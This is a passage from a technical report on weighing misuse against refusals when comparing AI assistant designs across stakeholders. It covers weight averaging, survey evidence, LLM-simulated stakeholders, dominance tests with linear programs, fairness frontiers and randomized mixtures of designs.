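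With three or more harms, an analyst can easily choose a third option by accident. Suppose one party's weights on misuse, refusals and leaks are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and another's are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The compromises between them lie on a straight line. If the analyst records a separate range for each weight (0.2 to 0.6, 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.4), the set also includes combinations that are not on that line, such as (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Suppose also that one design has 3 points less misuse, 6 points more refusals and 5 points fewer leaks than a second. Both parties prefer the first design, by 0.5 and 0.2 points of weighted harm. At (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) it is worse by 0.4, so the analyst would keep the second design even though both parties prefer the first. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* uses separate ranges of this kind and acknowledges that they include combinations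 nobody reported. This is cautious, but it makes dominance harder to establish.

### Averaging the stakeholders' weights

The most obvious compromise is an average. The best-known argument for it is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. He assumed that each person ranks lotteries over outcomes by expected utility, that the group does too, using the same probabilities, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant. If the group also prefers one lottery to another whenever every member does, the weights can all be chosen to be zero or positive.

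The proof starts by representing each lottery as a list of the members' expected utilities. Because the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, its utility can depend only on this list. The list for a fair coin flip between two lotteries is the average of their lists, and since the group uses expected utility, its utility for the coin flip is the average of its utilities for the two lotteries. A function that always turns averages into averages in this way must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

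In the running example, a weighted sum of the parties' weighted harms is also a weighted harm, with *w* equal to the weighted average of their weights. With equal coefficients, *w* is (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.8)/3 = 0.53. B then has the lowest weighted harm at 10.8, compared with 11.6 for C and D and 13.3 for A.

The theorem doesn't determine the coefficients. If the analyst multiplies all the regulator's utilities by ten, the regulator makes the same choices but has ten times as much influence on the sum. Equal coefficients therefore mean nothing until someone decides how to compare one party's utilities with another's. Making each party's weights sum to 1 means assuming that a one-point increase in both harms is equally bad for all three parties. The analyst could just as well assume this of a one-point increase in refusals alone, or in misuse alone.

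| What is equally bad for every party | Average weight on misuse | Best design |
|---|---|---|
| One point of each harm together | 0.53 | B |
| One point of refusals | 0.64 | B |
| One point of misuse | 0.46 | D |

In the last row, the users' weighted harm becomes *m* + 2.33*r*, the developer's *m* + *r* and the regulator's *m* + 0.25*r*. The users now have the largest numbers, so they pull the average towards their view. All three rows describe the same choices, so the parties' choices can't settle which row is right. Someone has to judge how different people's losses compare, and whether a regulator speaking for millions should count the same as one company. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* argues that a democratic process, such as a deliberative council with expert advisers, should decide how much each group counts.

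Averaging also gives stakeholders a reason to exaggerate. If the users claim a weight of 0 instead of 0.3, the average falls to 0.43 and their favourite, D, wins. The regulator can respond by claiming 1, which brings the average back to 0.5. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies how two parties could share control of one AI system and lists the incentive to misreport among the problems a workable negotiation method would still have to solve.

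### How much people disagree

*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports how people in the United States rank five values for an AI assistant: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. The researchers wrote ten scenarios, one for each pair of values, with two possible responses each. In one scenario, a user who has lost access to a psychiatrist asks for a schedule for coming off an antidepressant. The assistant can give the standard schedule with warnings, or explain the risks and point to affordable care. Participants answered every scenario twice, with the options in reverse order the second time, and the researchers counted only choices that were the same both times. They recruited 1,789 adults through the survey platform Prolific, with at least 100 in each of five political groups, and kept 1,649 after exclusions.

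Safety was the top value for 32.6% of participants, honesty for 22.6%, autonomy for 19.2%, helpfulness for 18.1% and equity for 7.6%. In the antidepressant scenario, which comes closest to the trade-off between misuse and refusals, 57% of those who answered consistently chose the safer response. In another scenario, a user wants help increasing the range and payload of a drone, supposedly for disaster relief, and 55% preferred the response that helped in full. The largest majority in any scenario was 74%. Political identity explained very little of the disagreement, so a developer couldn't represent it by consulting one progressive and one conservative.

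The researchers also gave the scenarios to 23 language models. In the drone scenario, the models chose full help in only 14% of consistent trials. They also sided against the 74% majority who wanted the assistant to write a satirical sketch as its author conceived it. This suggests developers and the public weigh refusals differently, although a model's default behaviour may reflect its developer's legal worries more than the developer's values.

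People's choices often didn't fit one fixed ranking of the five values. The researchers could check this for the 504 participants who answered all ten scenarios consistently, and 22.6% of them made choices that fit a ranking. The other 390 or so made circular choices, such as preferring safety to honesty, honesty to autonomy and autonomy to safety. Someone choosing at random would fit a ranking 11.7% of the time, because ten choices between two options can come out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 of these fit a ranking.

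This doesn't necessarily make them irrational, because each pair of values appeared in only one scenario and the stakes differed. Participants chose autonomy 54% of the time in the low-stakes scenarios (a resignation letter and the satirical sketch) and 46% in the high-stakes ones (the drone and stopping chemotherapy). Someone may reasonably value autonomy more when the worst outcome is a lost job. Analysts therefore have reason to ask about one kind of request at a time and not to expect a single weight to hold for medical questions, weapons and satire.

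The results show that people disagree, but can't be used to set *w*. The researchers calculated each person's profile from how often each value won, and a value can win often without being worth many points of another. Participants never learned how many people would be harmed or refused, so their answers don't show how many refusals they would accept to prevent one case of misuse. The sample is also American and online, and Mitic and colleagues plan to repeat the study in other regions.

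### Weights supplied by language models

Surveying people is slow, so some researchers have language models play the stakeholders instead. The October 2026 healthcare study mentioned earlier, *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, tested how reliable the resulting weights are.

In the first experiment, copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, played an intake worker, a care provider and a scheduler at an outpatient clinic. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and overtime from 1 to 9. At first, in all 12 combinations of role and clinic conditions, the agent gave relatively more weight to its own role's concern than the other two did, as intended. The agents then revised their scores over three rounds. When they exchanged only scores, this difference remained clear in three combinations and reversed in six. When they also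 exchanged arguments, it remained clear in one and reversed in three. A simple formula that moved everyone's scores towards the group average preserved the difference in all 12, because it necessarily keeps the agents' scores in the same order. An average of the first answers would therefore represent the roles better than the agents' discussion did.

The second experiment used choices instead of ratings. Two larger models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, played a patient, a physician and an operations manager. They chose between pairs of emergency department configurations, each described by its average waiting time and the weekly opening hours of a minor injuries unit. The models saw each pair in both orders. The smaller model picked the same configuration both times for only 19 to 26% of pairs, depending on the role, and the larger one for 29 to 61%. Human participants in Mitic and colleagues'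 study gave the same answer in both orders 79% of the time, although their task was different. The smaller model also chose the worse configuration in six of 30 questions where one option was better on both measures.

Choices this erratic are weak evidence about weights. For the smaller model acting as patient or physician, the 95% interval for the weight on waiting time ran from 0 to 1, which is the full range of possible values. For the larger model acting as operations manager, two reasonable estimates from the same choices were 0.645 and 0.662. They led to different configurations because the best choice changes at 0.658, but the two configurations were almost equally good at that weight.

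The uncertainty also changed the clinic schedules. In 10 of 16 cases, the average weights and the cautious worst-case rule led to different schedules. In one of these cases, the average-weights schedule had 50 minutes of waiting in total, 15 minutes of idle time and 6 of overtime. The cautious schedule had 23 minutes of waiting, 25 of idle time and 16 of overtime. It was 3.2% worse under the average weights and 4.4% better in the worst case.

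All the models came from one family and none was large, so stronger models may well answer more consistently. But the study didn't test whether the answers match those of real patients or staff, and consistency wouldn't show that they do. Until someone makes that comparison, a developer could use simulated stakeholders to try out a questionnaire, but should get the weights from people. The study's two checks, reversing the order of the options and including a pair with an obviously better option, would be worth using with people too.

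### Disagreement about facts

So far the parties have accepted the same harm scores. If they also disagree about facts, their statements about designs can be misleading. Suppose the developer is considering a new filter and nobody knows how it will behave on real traffic. It will either be stricter than the old one and move 10 points of harm from misuse to refusals, or be looser and move 10 points the other way. A regulator gives misuse a weight of 0.8 and thinks the probability that the filter is stricter is 0.8. For a user, both numbers are 0.2.

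| State | Misuse | Refusals | Regulator | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −10 | +10 | gains 6 | loses 6 |
| Second | +10 | −10 | loses 6 | gains 6 |

The regulator's gain in the first state is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and the other entries follow in the same way. The regulator expects to gain 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 6 = 3.6 points, and so does the user, who thinks the second state is more likely. Both therefore vote for the filter. But if they shared any single probability *p* for the first state, the regulator would expect to gain 6(2*p* − 1) and the user would expect to lose the same amount. At most one of them could then expect to gain, and at *p* = 0.5 neither would.

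The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. Unanimous support normally counts strongly in favour of an option, but Mongin argued that it does not when people agree only because their differences in values and beliefs happen to cancel out. The regulator supports the filter because it expects more refusals and less misuse, while the user supports it because they expect the opposite, so at least one of them is wrong about the filter's likely effects.

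An analyst who overlooks this can also get the weights wrong. Suppose she shares the regulator's belief that the filter will lower misuse by 6 points and raise refusals by 6. She would then infer from the user's support for the filter that the user's *w* is at least 0.5, when it is actually 0.2. To avoid this error, she should put the harm scores into the question ("would you accept 6 points more refusals for 6 points less misuse?") and ask separately what people believe the filter will do.

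Critch instead lets each party's own beliefs count. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the robot's sensors will show the cake with a red tint, and Bob is 90% sure they will show green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice on red and to Bob on green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 they would get from sharing. A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't follow this policy. Critch proved that when parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, a policy that captures all such mutual gains must evaluate each party's utility using that party's own beliefs. After each observation, it must also multiply each party's priority by the probability that party had assigned to that observation. If the parties share beliefs, their relative priorities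 never change, and the result is Harsanyi's weighted sum.

Critch's rule turns the parties' agreement about the filter into a bet on which state is true. With equal and fixed priorities, the average weight on misuse is 0.5 and the filter doesn't change the combined harm in either state. Under Critch's rule, if the first state is true, the regulator's priority rises to 0.8 and the user's falls to 0.2. The combined weight on misuse becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the filter lowers the combined harm by 3.6 points. In the second state, the combined weight is 0.32 and the reduction is again 3.6 points. The developer therefore keeps the filter in both states, and whichever party predicted wrongly loses 6 points.

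Critch allows such bets because parties who can't agree on a shared system may build rival ones, so it helps to make sharing as attractive as possible. That makes sense for two companies or governments that negotiate for themselves and understand the terms. It is less convincing for a public chat assistant, because the people whom an attacker would harm never agreed to the bet, and most users can't check their beliefs about a filter. Critch notes that his method is unrealistic when one party has information that the other lacks.

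For a decision that affects the public, Mongin's objection seems stronger. The developer can often settle the factual question by testing the filter on a small share of traffic, and either the regulator or the user would then withdraw their support. If no test is possible, the analyst can require that the filter make every party better off under at least one shared probability before she counts their agreement as a reason to adopt it. This filter does not meet that requirement.

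## Dominance over a family of utility functions

Pareto dominance removed only E, because it does not use what the stakeholders have said about how bad misuse is compared with refusals. A feasible weight set lets the analyst use that information. Each weight in the set gives one utility function, and together these functions form a *family*. Design X *dominates* Y *over the family* if X is at least as good as Y under every function in the family and better under at least one. The *undominated set* consists of the designs that no other candidate dominates over the family.

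In the running example, the stakeholders' weights on misuse range from 0.3 to 0.8. The table below shows the first design's weighted harm minus the second's, so a negative number means the first design is better.

| Pair | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 5.8 | 3.0 | −1.2 |
| A minus C | 7.1 | 2.5 | −4.4 |
| A minus D | 10.6 | 3.0 | −8.4 |
| B minus C | 1.3 | −0.5 | −3.2 |
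| B minus D | 4.8 | 0.0 | −7.2 |
| C minus D | 3.5 | 0.5 | −4.0 |

All the numbers are positive at 0.3 and negative at 0.8. In every pair, each design is better at one end of the range, so none of A, B, C and D is dominated.

Suppose the users change their minds, and everyone now accepts that a point of misuse is at least as bad as a point of refusals. The feasible weights then run from 0.5 to 0.8. B beats C at both ends of this range. It ties with D at 0.5 and beats D at 0.8. B therefore dominates both, and only A and B remain. The developer was indifferent between B and D, so it is no worse off without D.

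D is only narrowly eliminated. At a weight of 0.49, it is better than B by 0.24 points, so it would have remained an option if the stakeholders had agreed only that misuse was almost as bad as refusals. The case against C is stronger, because B is better than C at every weight above 0.44.

### Why checking the corners is enough

With two harms, as the previous section showed, the analyst only has to check the two ends of the interval. With more harms, linear statements produce a shape with flat sides, and its corner points play the same role as the ends. To compare X with Y, the analyst looks at the difference in weighted harm,

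Δ(*w*) = *w*₁(*h*₁(X) − *h*₁(Y)) + *w*₂(*h*₂(X) − *h*₂(Y)) + …

X is at least as good as Y under every feasible weight if the largest value of Δ is zero or less. We can find that value by solving a linear program, which maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. A second linear program finds the smallest value, and X is better than Y under at least one feasible weight if that value is negative. If both values are zero, the two designs are equally good under all feasible weights, so neither dominates.

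Every point in a flat-sided shape of this kind is a weighted average of its corners. Because Δ is linear, its value at that point is the same weighted average of its values at the corners, so it lies between the smallest and largest of them. Δ therefore reaches its largest and smallest values at corners. For example, a weight of 0.6 is two-thirds of 0.5 plus one-third of 0.8. B minus D is 0 at 0.5 and −7.2 at 0.8, so it is −2.4 at 0.6.

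Suppose the stakeholders also care about privacy leaks and agree that a point of misuse is at least as bad as a point of refusals, which is at least as bad as a point of leaks. The set of possible weights on misuse, refusals and leaks then has three corners: (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If X is 2 points lower than Y on misuse, 1 point higher on refusals and 1 point lower on leaks, Δ is −2, −0.5 and −0.67 at these corners. Because Δ is negative at all three, X dominates Y even though it refuses more legitimate requests.

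Listing the corners is practical only when there are few of them. If there are 20 harms and no weight may exceed 0.1, each corner gives ten harms a weight of 0.1 and the rest 0, so there are 184,756 corners. A linear program avoids the list by using the inequalities directly.

### Smaller and larger families

If X is at least as good as Y under every function in a family, the same is true for any part of that family. Narrowing the range of feasible weights therefore tends to shrink the undominated set, as it did when the range went from 0.3–0.8 to 0.5–0.8. Ties are an exception. If the stakeholders agreed on a weight of exactly 0.5, B and D would tie, so neither would dominate the other and D would return to the undominated set.

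Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2022), in *Multi-Target Decision Making under Conditions of Severe Uncertainty*, narrow the family in another way, by requiring every strict preference to be worth at least a minimum amount of utility. Raising the minimum rules out functions that give a strict preference almost no weight. They prove that raising it never adds an option to the undominated set.

At the other extreme, the family might contain all non-negative weights. Each corner then puts all the weight on one harm, so Δ there is the difference between the two designs on that harm. Checking the corners means checking that X is no worse than Y on every harm, which is Pareto dominance. Any statement from the stakeholders can only narrow this family.

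### Accepting a single trade-off

Some people would rather say which trade-offs they would accept than put limits on a weight. Marinescu, Razak and Wilson (2012), in *Multi-objective Influence Diagrams*, show how much one such answer can help. An influence diagram sets out a sequence of decisions, the chance events around them and the resulting payoffs. In the multi-objective version, each outcome has a separate payoff for each objective. A policy is a plan for every decision, and the software looks for policies whose expected payoffs no other policy dominates.

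In their example, an oil prospector decides whether to pay for a seismic test and then whether to drill. She wants a high financial payoff and little environmental damage.

| Policy | Expected payoff | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Test, then drill on a good or fair result | 22.5 | 17.56 |
| Drill without testing | 20 | 14.2 |
| Test, then drill only on a good result | 11 | 12.78 |
| Neither test nor drill | 0 | 0 |

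None of these policies Pareto-dominates another. Suppose the prospector says she would accept 12 units of damage for a payoff of 50. At that rate, 1.42 extra units of damage require an extra payoff of 5.92. Drilling without testing causes 1.42 units more damage than testing and drilling only on a good result, but pays 9 more, so it now dominates that policy. The other three policies remain undominated. Moving from the second policy to the first, for example, would add only 2.5 to the payoff and 3.36 units of damage, and the prospector hasn't said whether she would accept such a poor rate.

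This reasoning assumes that anyone who accepts a trade-off also accepts any multiple of it, and accepts it whatever the starting levels. Under these assumptions, X is at least as good as Y if the change from Y to X is at least as good as some combination of accepted trade-offs, each in a non-negative amount. A linear program can check whether such a combination exists.

In the running example, the statement that misuse matters at least as much as refusals makes it acceptable to exchange one more point of refusals for one point less misuse. Moving from D to B takes exactly 12 of these exchanges. Moving from C to B takes four and lowers misuse by one further point. Moving from B to A raises refusals by 10 points but lowers misuse by only 4, so no number of exchanges justifies it. The trade-off test therefore leaves A and B, as the weight test does. Farkas' lemma guarantees that the two tests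 agree whenever they start from the same statements.

Two trade-offs can together establish dominance that neither establishes alone. In one of Marinescu and colleagues' examples, restated here as harms, a stakeholder accepts 1 more point of misuse and 1 more point of leaks in exchange for 2 fewer points of refusals. The stakeholder also accepts 3 more points of refusals in exchange for 4 fewer points of misuse. Adding half of the second trade-off to the first gives 1 less point of misuse, half a point less of refusals and 1 more point of leaks. A design with 1 less point of misuse, 1 less point of refusals and 1 more point of leaks than another improves on this combined trade-off, so it dominates the other design.

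Marinescu and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated problems with two objectives and five decisions. For the largest problem size, adding one trade-off reduced the average number of undominated results from 10,422 to 268. Across five problem sizes, the reduction was between 11-fold and 58-fold. These ratios are rough because the averages don't cover the same problems. At the largest size, without any trade-off, the software finished 4 of 10 problems within 20 minutes, while with one it finished 41 of 100 problem and trade-off pairs. The trade-offs were also randomly generated, and cautious people might accept only weaker ones. When the researchers added a second trade-off in the opposite direction, which limits the exchange rate from both sides, the median number of undominated results fell to one or two.

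### Uncertain probabilities as well as uncertain weights

The analyst may also be unsure how a design will behave. Take the new filter from the previous section, which moves 10 points of harm from misuse to refusals if it turns out to be strict, and 10 points the other way if it turns out to be loose. If *p* is the probability that it is strict, the expected change in weighted harm is

(10 − 20*w*)(2*p* − 1).

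The change in weighted harm is linear in *w* for a fixed *p* and linear in *p* for a fixed *w*, so the analyst only needs to check the combinations of the two ranges' endpoints. If both *w* and *p* lie between 0.5 and 0.8, the change is 0 at three of the four combinations and −3.6 at the fourth, so using the filter dominates not using it. If *p* could be as low as 0.4, the filter would no longer dominate, because it would raise the weighted harm by 1.2 points at *w* = 0.8 and *p* = 0.4. Jansen and colleagues prove the general version, in which the analyst solves one linear program over the utility functions for each corner of the set of probabilities.

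This test also combines the regulator's weight of 0.8 with the user's probability of 0.2. At that combination, the filter raises the weighted harm by 3.6 points, so the test doesn't count Mongin's spurious unanimity as agreement.

Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021), in *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*, applied both kinds of uncertainty to a real decision. In November 2012, marmorkrebs turned up in Sweden. This invasive crayfish reproduces by cloning, so even one survivor can start a population. Twelve were removed at once, but by the next spring nobody knew whether others had survived the cold winter. Managers had six options:

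- do nothing except inform the public
- catch the crayfish by fishing
- drain the water and remove them by hand
- drain, dredge and sieve
- drain and use a biocide
- drain and raise the pH.

The researchers put the initial probability that crayfish were still present between 0.1 and 0.9, and the probability that trial fishing would detect them between 0.1 and 0.5. The trial fishing found none. An expert scored the options from 1 to 4 on their effects on other species, the duration of those effects, feasibility and cost. He then compared guaranteed outcomes with lotteries. These comparisons limited the possible weights to a set with eight corners, in which the weight on feasibility ranged from 0.30 to 0.39 and the weight on cost from 0.01 to 0.04.

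Sahlin and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest expected utility of each option, and removed an option if its highest value was below another's lowest. This excluded the biocide and the higher pH. Repeating the analysis at each extreme combination of the presence and detection probabilities also excluded dredging and sieving. The other three options remained, including doing nothing, which the managers had chosen. Fishing had the best worst-case expected utility.

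This rule, called interval dominance, removes fewer options than comparing pairs of options at the same weight does. With weights from 0.3 to 0.8, B's weighted harm runs from 9.2 to 12.2 and E's from 10.4 to 13.9. The ranges overlap, so interval dominance keeps E even though B is better at every weight. Sahlin and colleagues used the rule because the choice of option affects the probability that crayfish remain.

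By the study's scores and weights, doing nothing is better than the biocide whatever the uncertain probabilities are. Doing nothing would be worth about 2 even if the crayfish were certainly present, while the biocide, which the experts expected always to work, would be worth at most 1.7. The biocide ranks lower mainly because it has the lowest feasibility score. A failed eradication only reduces two of the scores to 1, which may understate the damage if the species spreads across the country. A manager who feared that outcome would need a longer scale or a wider range of weights.

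### Curved values and thresholds

A weighted sum treats every point of a harm as equally bad. Suppose the family instead contains every utility function that falls when any harm rises. If X Pareto-dominates Y, all these functions rank X higher. If it doesn't, and the two designs have different scores, Y is better on at least one harm, and a function that puts nearly all its weight on that harm ranks Y higher. Dominance over this family is therefore Pareto dominance again, so allowing curved functions removes the same designs as using only weighted sums, as long as nobody has narrowed the weights.

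When the range of weights is narrower, the shape of the utility function can affect which designs dominate. Suppose a stakeholder believes that users will abandon an assistant that refuses more than 12% of legitimate requests, and so adds 5 points of harm to any design above that limit. At a weight of 0.5, B's total rises from 11 to 16, while C stays at 11.5 and D at 11, so B no longer dominates C or D.

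B dominates C and D for many other curves. Suppose the two harms still add up, and each further point of misuse is at least as bad as each further point of refusals, whatever the level of either harm. D has 12 points more misuse than B and 12 points fewer refusals, so its extra misuse is at least as bad as the refusals it avoids, and B is at least as good as D. The stakeholder with the 12% limit rejects this premise because they consider crossing the limit worse than an ordinary point of misuse. An analyst should therefore check that a statement such as "misuse is at least as bad" holds at every level before using it to remove a design.

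Linear programs can handle curved utility functions if the unknowns are the utilities of the possible outcomes instead of the weights. The judgment that going from 13% to 20% misuse is worse than going from 8% to 13% then becomes a linear inequality. Jansen and colleagues use this approach and also allow for objectives whose levels can be ranked but have no meaningful distances between them, such as incidents rated only as minor, serious or catastrophic. Going from catastrophic to minor is at least as large an improvement as going from serious to minor, because the first change includes the second. But the ranking doesn't determine whether going from catastrophic to serious is a larger improvement than going from serious to minor.

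### Penalties for inequality between groups

All the functions so far rank a design lower if one harm rises and the others stay the same. People who care about inequality may not always do so. Suppose an assistant has two equally large groups of users. B refuses 12.5% of one group's legitimate requests and 15.5% of the other's, while E refuses 16% of both, so the averages are still 14% and 16%. E is worse for both groups and answers more misuse, but it treats the groups equally. At a weight of 0.5, B's weighted harm is 11 and E's is 12.5, so anyone who adds more than half a point of harm for each percentage point of the gap between the groups' refusal rates prefers E.

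In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021) study such preferences for algorithms that make decisions about individuals, such as whether a patient needs treatment. The error for each of two groups, Red and Blue, is the average loss from the decisions about its members. One pair of errors *fairness-accuracy dominates* another if neither group's error is higher, the absolute gap between the errors is no larger, and at least one of these three quantities is smaller. In effect, this is Pareto dominance with the gap as a third harm. The *fairness-accuracy frontier* is the set of achievable pairs that no other achievable pair dominates.

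The corresponding family contains every complete ranking of error pairs that respects this dominance relation. It includes rankings that minimise the average error, the error of the worse-off group, the gap (with ties going to the lower average error), or the average error subject to a limit on the gap.

Liang and colleagues prove that an achievable pair is on the frontier exactly when some ranking in the family makes it the unique best achievable choice. If a pair is off the frontier, some achievable pair dominates it, and every ranking in the family places the dominating pair higher. For each pair on the frontier, they construct a ranking with two tiers. The upper tier contains that pair and every pair that would dominate it, and the lower tier contains all others. Within each tier, pairs with lower total error rank higher. Since nothing achievable dominates the chosen pair, it is the only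 achievable pair in the upper tier, and removing it from the frontier would remove the best choice under that ranking.

The same points are also best, or tied for best, under simpler preferences based on a positively weighted sum of the two errors plus a penalty proportional to the gap.

The shape of the frontier depends on the algorithm's inputs. Inputs are *group-balanced* if, roughly, each group has a lower error than the other under the algorithm that is best for it. They are *group-skewed* if one group has the lower error even under the algorithm that is best for the other group. Liang and colleagues illustrate balance with borrowers who often change address. High-income borrowers may move for better jobs and low-income borrowers because of evictions, so frequent moves can be a good sign in one group and a bad sign in the other.

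Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of each group is creditworthy and that the sign is right 70% of the time when the lender reads it correctly for that group. If the lender can't see incomes, either reading gives one group an error rate of 30% and the other 70%, and switching readings swaps the two rates. Ignoring the sign gives both groups 50%. Moving to equal errors therefore raises one group's rate by 20 points and lowers the other's by 20, so the lender can close the gap without making both groups worse off.

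In one of Liang and colleagues' examples of skewed inputs, half of each group needs treatment, and a test is always right for Red patients but right for only 60% of Blue patients. The algorithm doesn't receive a patient's group as an input. It can follow the test, ignore it and flip a coin, or follow the test for half of the patients and flip a coin for the rest.

| Share of patients for whom the algorithm uses the test | Red error (%) | Blue error (%) | Gap |
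|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Half | 25 | 45 | 20 |
| None | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Flipping a coin is worse for both groups than using the test, yet all three rows are on the frontier. Using the test more lowers the Red error by five points for every point it lowers the Blue error, so the gap widens by four points. With this information, no algorithm can lower both errors without widening the gap. Someone who weighs both groups' errors equally prefers the coin to the test if a point of the gap matters more to them than 1.5 points of either group's error. Someone who insists on a gap of at most 20 points and otherwise wants the fewest errors would choose the middle row.

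The general theorem follows the same pattern. With balanced inputs, Red's best point and Blue's best point lie on opposite sides of the line of equal errors, or touch it. Moving between them trades one group's errors against the other's, and the fairness-accuracy frontier is the ordinary Pareto frontier. If the inputs are skewed in favour of Red, both points lie on the same side of the line. The frontier then continues past Blue's best point to the point with the smallest gap between the groups' errors, and both groups' errors rise along the extension. In the *Journal of Political Economy* version, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) conclude that making an algorithm fairer at the expense of more errors for both groups is justified if and only if the inputs are group-skewed. "Justified" here means best for at least one preference in the family, so many people would still choose the more accurate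 algorithm even when the inputs are skewed.

Some people do hold such preferences. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Fisman and others in which 31% of participants chose a more equal division of money that left everyone with less. They take no position on whether these preferences are right. A developer whose stakeholders all reject them can leave them out of the family and use ordinary Pareto dominance. Otherwise the developer should add the gap as an extra column before removing any designs, so that E remains available to stakeholders who might prefer it.

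Better information can remove some of these choices. If the algorithm also knows each patient's group, it can use the test for Blue patients and deliberately make mistakes about some Red ones, so that both groups have a 40% error rate, which dominates the coin. This option is on the frontier along with 0% for Red and 40% for Blue, even though Blue patients gain nothing from the deliberate Red errors. Liang and colleagues prove that when the inputs reveal group identity, the worse-off group has its lowest achievable error everywhere on the frontier. They also examined two healthcare datasets and found skewed inputs in one and borderline balance in the other.

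The theorem assumes that the designer can choose any algorithm, including random mixtures of others. If a developer has only a short list of designs, one that is worse for both groups than another on the list may remain undominated, even with balanced inputs. Suppose the lender could choose only among designs with error rates for the two groups of 30% and 70%, 70% and 30%, and 75% and 75%. The last would be undominated because it has no gap between the groups. A mixture that used each of the first two for a random half of the borrowers would give both groups a 50% error rate and dominate the last design.

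## Undominated designs that are never the best

No other design dominates C when the weight on misuse is between 0.3 and 0.8, but nobody with a weight in that range would choose C from the list.

| Weight on misuse | Design with the lowest weighted harm |
|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.5 | D |
| 0.5 to 0.714 | B |
| 0.714 to 0.8 | A |

The two neighbouring designs tie at weights of 0.5 and 0.714. C is better than B only at weights below 0.44, and better than D only at weights above 0.53. These ranges don't overlap, so C is never better than both. It comes closest at 0.5, where its weighted harm is 11.5 and that of B and D is 11.

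A design is *possibly optimal* if it is best, or tied for best, at some feasible weight. It is *uniquely optimal for some weights* if it is better than every other candidate at some feasible weight. A, B and D meet both definitions, and C meets neither.

A design can also be possibly optimal even when another design dominates it. If the weights run only from 0.5 to 0.8, B dominates D, but D still ties with B for best at 0.5. The undominated designs are then A and B, while the possibly optimal designs are A, B and D. With the wider range, C was undominated but not possibly optimal, so neither set always contains the other. A design that is the only best one at some weight always belongs to both sets, because any design that dominated it would have to be at least as good at every weight, including that one.

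To classify a design, the analyst finds the feasible weight at which its margin over its best rival is largest. If that margin is positive, the design is uniquely optimal at that weight. If it is zero, the design can only tie for best, and if it is negative, the design is never best. B's largest margin is 1.4 points, at a weight of 0.6, and C's is −0.5 points. Classification takes one linear program per design, so 100 designs take 100 programs. Checking whether each design is dominated by each of the others would take up to 9,900 programs.

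"Undominated" has a different meaning in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where researchers train a system on several rewards at once and call its rule for choosing actions a policy. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) and *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) both define the "undominated set" as the policies that are best under at least one utility function. This report calls such designs possibly optimal. By the papers' definition, C would not be undominated when the utility functions are weighted sums, even though no single design dominates it.

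### Where C lies

If the analyst plots the five designs with misuse on the horizontal axis and refusals on the vertical axis, better designs lie towards the lower left. For a given weight *w* on misuse, all points with the same weighted harm lie on a straight line with slope −*w*/(1 − *w*). The best design is the first point this line touches as it moves outwards from the origin. At a weight of 0.5, the line touches B and D together. Higher weights on misuse make the line steeper, so it touches B first and, at high enough weights, A. Flatter lines touch D first.

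The lower convex boundary of the designs runs straight from A to B and then straight from B to D, like a string pulled tight beneath the points. At 13% misuse, the boundary is at 9% refusals, and C is one percentage point above it at 10%. Whatever weights are given to the two harms, B or D has a lower weighted sum than C, so training a model to minimise a weighted sum can't produce a design like C.

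If C refused 8.5% of legitimate requests, it would be uniquely optimal at weights around 0.5. At exactly 9%, it would tie with B and D at a weight of 0.5, so it would be possibly optimal but never uniquely optimal.

C's distance from the boundary is small compared with the measurement error. If the developer tests each design on 1,000 separate prompts per harm, the one-point gap has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so C would appear to lie below the boundary in roughly 28% of samples. The developer should therefore be as cautious about declaring a design never best as about declaring it dominated.

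### Mixing B and D

C is undominated only if the developer must choose a single design. If the developer instead sends a random 60% of traffic to B and the other 40% to D, the misuse score is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 20 = 12.8, and the refusal score is 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 2 = 9.2.

| | Misuse | Refusals | Users (0.3) | Developer (0.5) | Regulator (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 13.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 12.4 |
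| 60% B, 40% D | 12.8 | 9.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 12.1 |

The mixture Pareto-dominates C, so all three parties prefer it. Any mixture that sends between 58.4% and 66.6% of traffic to B also dominates C.

This is an instance of a general theorem. Suppose the set of feasible weights is convex (it contains every average of its members) and contains its limits, as it does when it is defined by the linear statements described earlier. Then a design is never best if and only if some mixture of the other designs beats it at every feasible weight.

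If a mixture beats C on every harm, C is never the best design. The mixture's weighted harm is the average of its component designs' weighted harms, so at any weight where the mixture beats C, at least one of those designs does too. The converse follows from a game in which C's defender picks a weight and an opponent picks a design. If C is never best, an opponent who knows the weight can always pick a better design. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the opponent can guarantee the same minimum margin without knowing the weight, by committing to a suitable mixture in advance. In the example, this mixture is 62.5% B and 37.5% D. It scores 12.5 on misuse and 9.5 on refusals, half a point better than C on each harm and therefore at every weight.

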